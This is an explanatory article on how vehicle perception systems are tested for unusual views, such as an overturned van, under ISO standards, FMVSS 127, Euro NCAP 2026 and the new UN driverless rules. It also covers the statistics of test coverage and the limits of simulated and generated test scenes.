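Machines that can safely pause can also look again from another position. A new photograph shows the hidden side of an object, which a generator can only approximate. Singhal and colleagues used FOCAL's energy to guide a camera that could move and turn freely in eight virtual scenes. The camera tended to settle on prominent objects at upright angles, though not reliably, and trying 500 positions took about four minutes of computing. A warehouse robot might have time for a shorter search before it picks up something it doesn't recognise.

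## How are perception systems tested for unusual views before approval?

In official tests, a car encounters a few upright objects from a few directions. Neither the US automatic braking rule nor Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, includes a test with a vehicle lying on its side. International standards and new United Nations rules cover such hazards in principle, but leave manufacturers to identify them, choose the tests and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

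In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can test them afterwards. Euro NCAP's ratings have no legal force, but buyers see them.

### Hazards without a broken part

A car can fail to detect an overturned van even when its camera, computer and brakes all work as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (June 2022), covers such hazards. The standard is current but under review. ISO traces these hazards to gaps in the specification and limits in the system's performance. For example, the specification has a gap if the engineers never considered vehicles on their sides, but the problem is performance if they did and the detector still misses them.

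The method sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Engineers test the system in known hazardous situations and improve it until the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown hazardous situations with road driving and varied simulations, and keep watching for them after the cars go on sale.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies similar thinking to machine learning. It describes properties of an AI system that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument. Its August 2024 draft has sections on measures and thresholds, system architecture, and data. For an overturned van, the data work would include checking how many training pictures show one, and from which sides. But the document doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail, and neither standard sets a list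 of poses or a maximum error rate.

### A van on its side, from hazard to acceptance

Suppose engineers apply this method to a van lying across a motorway lane. The main hazard is that the car doesn't brake and hits the van at full speed. The engineers rate how severe the harm would be and whether a driver could prevent it. In an empty robotaxi, nobody is there to prevent it. They also consider the opposite error of braking hard for something harmless that resembles an overturned van.

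Next they look for conditions that could trigger the failure. The camera may see only the van's roof or underside, or the radar software may ignore stationary objects. The car may also brake only when both sensors agree. Each cause needs a different remedy, such as more training images, a lidar or a new rule for combining the sensors' data.

The soft target cars used on test tracks imitate upright vehicles, so engineers would probably need a real wreck or a special dummy to test an overturned one. A test driver can approach it and steer away at the last moment while the test car's computer records whether the system would have braked. The engineers would repeat this with the target's roof, underside, front and back facing the test car, at several distances and in different light.

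Finally, the company has to decide how many failures it can accept. Suppose it tolerates one collision with an overturned vehicle per billion kilometres, and its cars encounter such a vehicle once every 10 million kilometres (both figures invented). The cars would then have 100 encounters per billion kilometres, so the system may fail in at most 1% of them. If encounters are ten times as common, the limit falls to 0.1%. The limit therefore depends on how often these encounters happen, and companies often lack that data.

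### The US braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. Most manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029, according to *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online federal code. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in one pedestrian test. In January 2025, a car industry group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, but the code still gave the 2029 date in August 2026.

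The rule defines a "lead vehicle" as a test target in the same lane that faces the same way as the car being tested. The car always approaches the target from directly behind, in daylight. Neither a van on its side nor a lorry crossing the road fits this definition. A system trained mainly on rear views, like the camera in the Williston crash, could therefore pass these tests and still fail to recognise the side of a trailer.

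Testers can vary the speed much more than the view of the target. They can approach a stopped target at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. The target can also move slowly or brake, but its heading stays the same.

In the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy crosses from the right or left, or stands or walks ahead of the car, facing away. A child dummy steps out from behind two parked cars. The tests therefore cover the sides and back of an upright person, but not the front, or a person who has fallen or uses a wheelchair. The dummy follows ISO 19206-2:2018, which NIST, the US standards institute, lists among the documents incorporated into the rule. Euro NCAP uses the same specification, so a manufacturer could tune a system to one kind of dummy and do well in both sets of tests.

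Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets at night. The tests also exclude rain, fog and driving towards or away from a low sun.

Two further tests check for false alarms at 80 kilometres an hour. In one, the car drives over a steel plate on the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake hard in either test, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the car brake for everything.

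### Euro NCAP's deliberate variations

Euro NCAP has used a broader set of tests since January 2026. The targets in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) include a car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist, and adult and child pedestrians. Other cars are viewed from behind, the front and the side, because some tests involve junctions and oncoming traffic.

| | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP 2026 |
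|---|---|---|
| Status | mandatory from September 2029 for most manufacturers | rating without legal force, in use since January 2026 |
| Views of another vehicle | rear | rear, front and side |
| Extra turn of a stationary car | none | 10° one way or 20° the other |
| Views of a pedestrian | sides and back | sides, back and front |
| Standard light for vehicle tests | daylight | daylight |
| Standard light for pedestrian tests | daylight or near darkness | daylight, or night with or without streetlights |
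| Vehicle or person lying down | no | no |

Euro NCAP calls its deliberate changes to tests "robustness layers". One layer turns a stationary car or motorcycle by 10 degrees one way or 20 degrees the other. For the car, the laboratory picks at random between this change and a test in which a human rather than a robot steers, so it may never turn the car.

Failing the test with the turned car lowers the score by only about 0.02 of the 60 points available for frontal collisions, because the eight robustness layers for this scenario are worth 0.15 points in total, split equally.

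In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe early trials on four cars. In some trials, the stationary target was turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees. They report that even small changes in a target's orientation could greatly reduce some cars' performance. Euro NCAP left some of the trial conditions out of its 2026 tests for reasons of feasibility, repeatability and relevance. From 2029, it aims to assess wider ranges of conditions, including heading angles.

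Manufacturers provide their own road data for most changes that affect perception, such as a lorry instead of a car, an unusual colour or shape, rain, or a low sun. The laboratory doesn't normally check these on a track, but Euro NCAP can request a check of some other changes, including roadside clutter. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the clutter, including bins, bollards, parked bicycles, poles of three thicknesses and a dark SUV just beyond the pedestrian's path.

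Random selection makes it harder to prepare for particular tests. Palao and colleagues report that, in the scenario where the car ahead brakes, the number of test cases has grown from four to 77, combining 11 speeds with seven impact positions. The manufacturer predicts the result for each, and the laboratory normally checks five. If 10% of the predictions were wrong, all five checks would still match the predictions about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

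### What the United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists as No. 185. The other is a technical regulation that also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. New UN regulations normally take effect about six months after the UN notifies member countries, so No. 185 was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The rules don't cover assisted driving (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so they wouldn't have applied to the Tesla at Williston.

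Manufacturers must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system can drive safely.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. This approach can cover hazards that no fixed list of tests would include. But if the manufacturer overlooks overturned vehicles, an assessor has to think of them, because no standard test will reveal the omission. The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)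 but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Why testing every view is impractical

To test a van in steps of 10 degrees, a team needs 36 values of yaw, 18 of pitch and 36 of roll:

36 × 18 × 36 = 23,328 orientations

Five distances and three lighting levels raise this to 349,920 combinations. At ten minutes each, track tests of a single van on an empty road would take more than six and a half years of round-the-clock work. The 10-degree steps may also be too coarse, since Alcorn and colleagues found that changes of about 8 degrees could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Steps of 5 degrees would multiply the number of combinations by eight.

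Much of this grid is unnecessary for road vehicles, because a van on flat ground usually rests on its wheels, its roof or one of its sides. Testing these four positions at 36 headings each, with the same distances and lighting levels, gives 4 × 36 × 5 × 3 = 2,160 combinations, or 15 days of continuous testing. These tests leave out a van that leans on a barrier or lies half hidden in a ditch, and the team would have to repeat them for lorries, buses and motorcycles.

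Random sampling needs fewer tests, but it gives only a statistical limit on the failure rate. If 300 independent trials all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the team drew those trials uniformly from the full grid, nearly 3,500 of the 349,920 combinations could still fail. These failures might all lie close together, for instance where the underside of the van faces the car at night. A worst-case search could find a cluster like this that random sampling misses.

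If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to support the same 1% limit rises to about 470. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred video frames from a single approach to a van are closer to one trial than to 300, because the same error can persist throughout the approach.

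And the limit applies only to the range sampled. Suppose a team tests only vans, but a fifth of the overturned vehicles on real roads are tankers. If the system fails on 1% of vans and on every tanker, its overall failure rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

All 300 tests could still have gone perfectly.

### Simulated and generated scenes

Simulation makes it practical to test large numbers of combinations. Leclerc and colleagues reported that detailed scenes took 15 seconds per image to render. At that speed, a hundred computers could render all 349,920 combinations in about 15 hours. A full driving test takes longer because the software must also simulate lidar, radar, other traffic and the car's response.

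Engineers used to build most simulated scenes from 3D models or recorded drives, but generative models can now create new ones. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions and the road layout, and they can use written instructions to change the weather and time of day. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado and an elephant, which its cars are unlikely to meet often enough for ordinary testing.

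A generator like this could put an overturned tanker on hundreds of roads. Its broad training may help with objects that are rare in a company's recordings. But if its training data shows few tankers from below, it may generate an underside that is too simple or has the wrong lidar reflections. The perception system could then pass in simulation and fail on the road. AdvDreamer may have had the reverse problem, with flaws in its generated pictures causing some of the errors in its tests.

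To count a simulated pass as evidence, a manufacturer has to know how often such a pass would be a failure in reality. For the same set of situations,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share that pass in simulation but fail in reality

If a system passes 300,000 independent simulated trials, the first term is below about 0.001%. To limit the second term, engineers have to recreate a random sample of the scenes on a track and compare the results. If they recreate 300 and find no false passes, the second term could still be nearly 1%, so the limit on the real failure rate is also about 1%. The extra simulated trials hardly lower it. In the room that Leclerc and colleagues recreated, the classifier's results on renders and photographs disagreed in 15% of cases, counting both directions, which is far too often to support a 1% claim.

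The comparison has to include unusual views, because a simulator that reproduces upright cars perfectly may still reproduce an overturned one inaccurately. It also has to cover each sensor and the final braking decision, since a simulated image that looks realistic to a person may still produce different detections from a real one.

A proposed amendment to the UN rules, published by GlobalAutoRegs in June 2026, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts are also considering virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations, but they have not settled all the details.

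Euro NCAP already accepts simulation for some predictions and checks a random sample on the track. A manufacturer that uses simulation must simulate the whole range it claims, not only the easy cases. If the laboratory confirms three of five standard predictions, the manufacturer keeps 60% of the points if it made the predictions with an accepted simulation, but gets none if it provided no supporting evidence.

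Simulated failures are easier to use as evidence than simulated passes. Engineers can recreate the scene with a real vehicle, and if the system fails again, they have found a real hazard without having to prove that the simulator is otherwise accurate.
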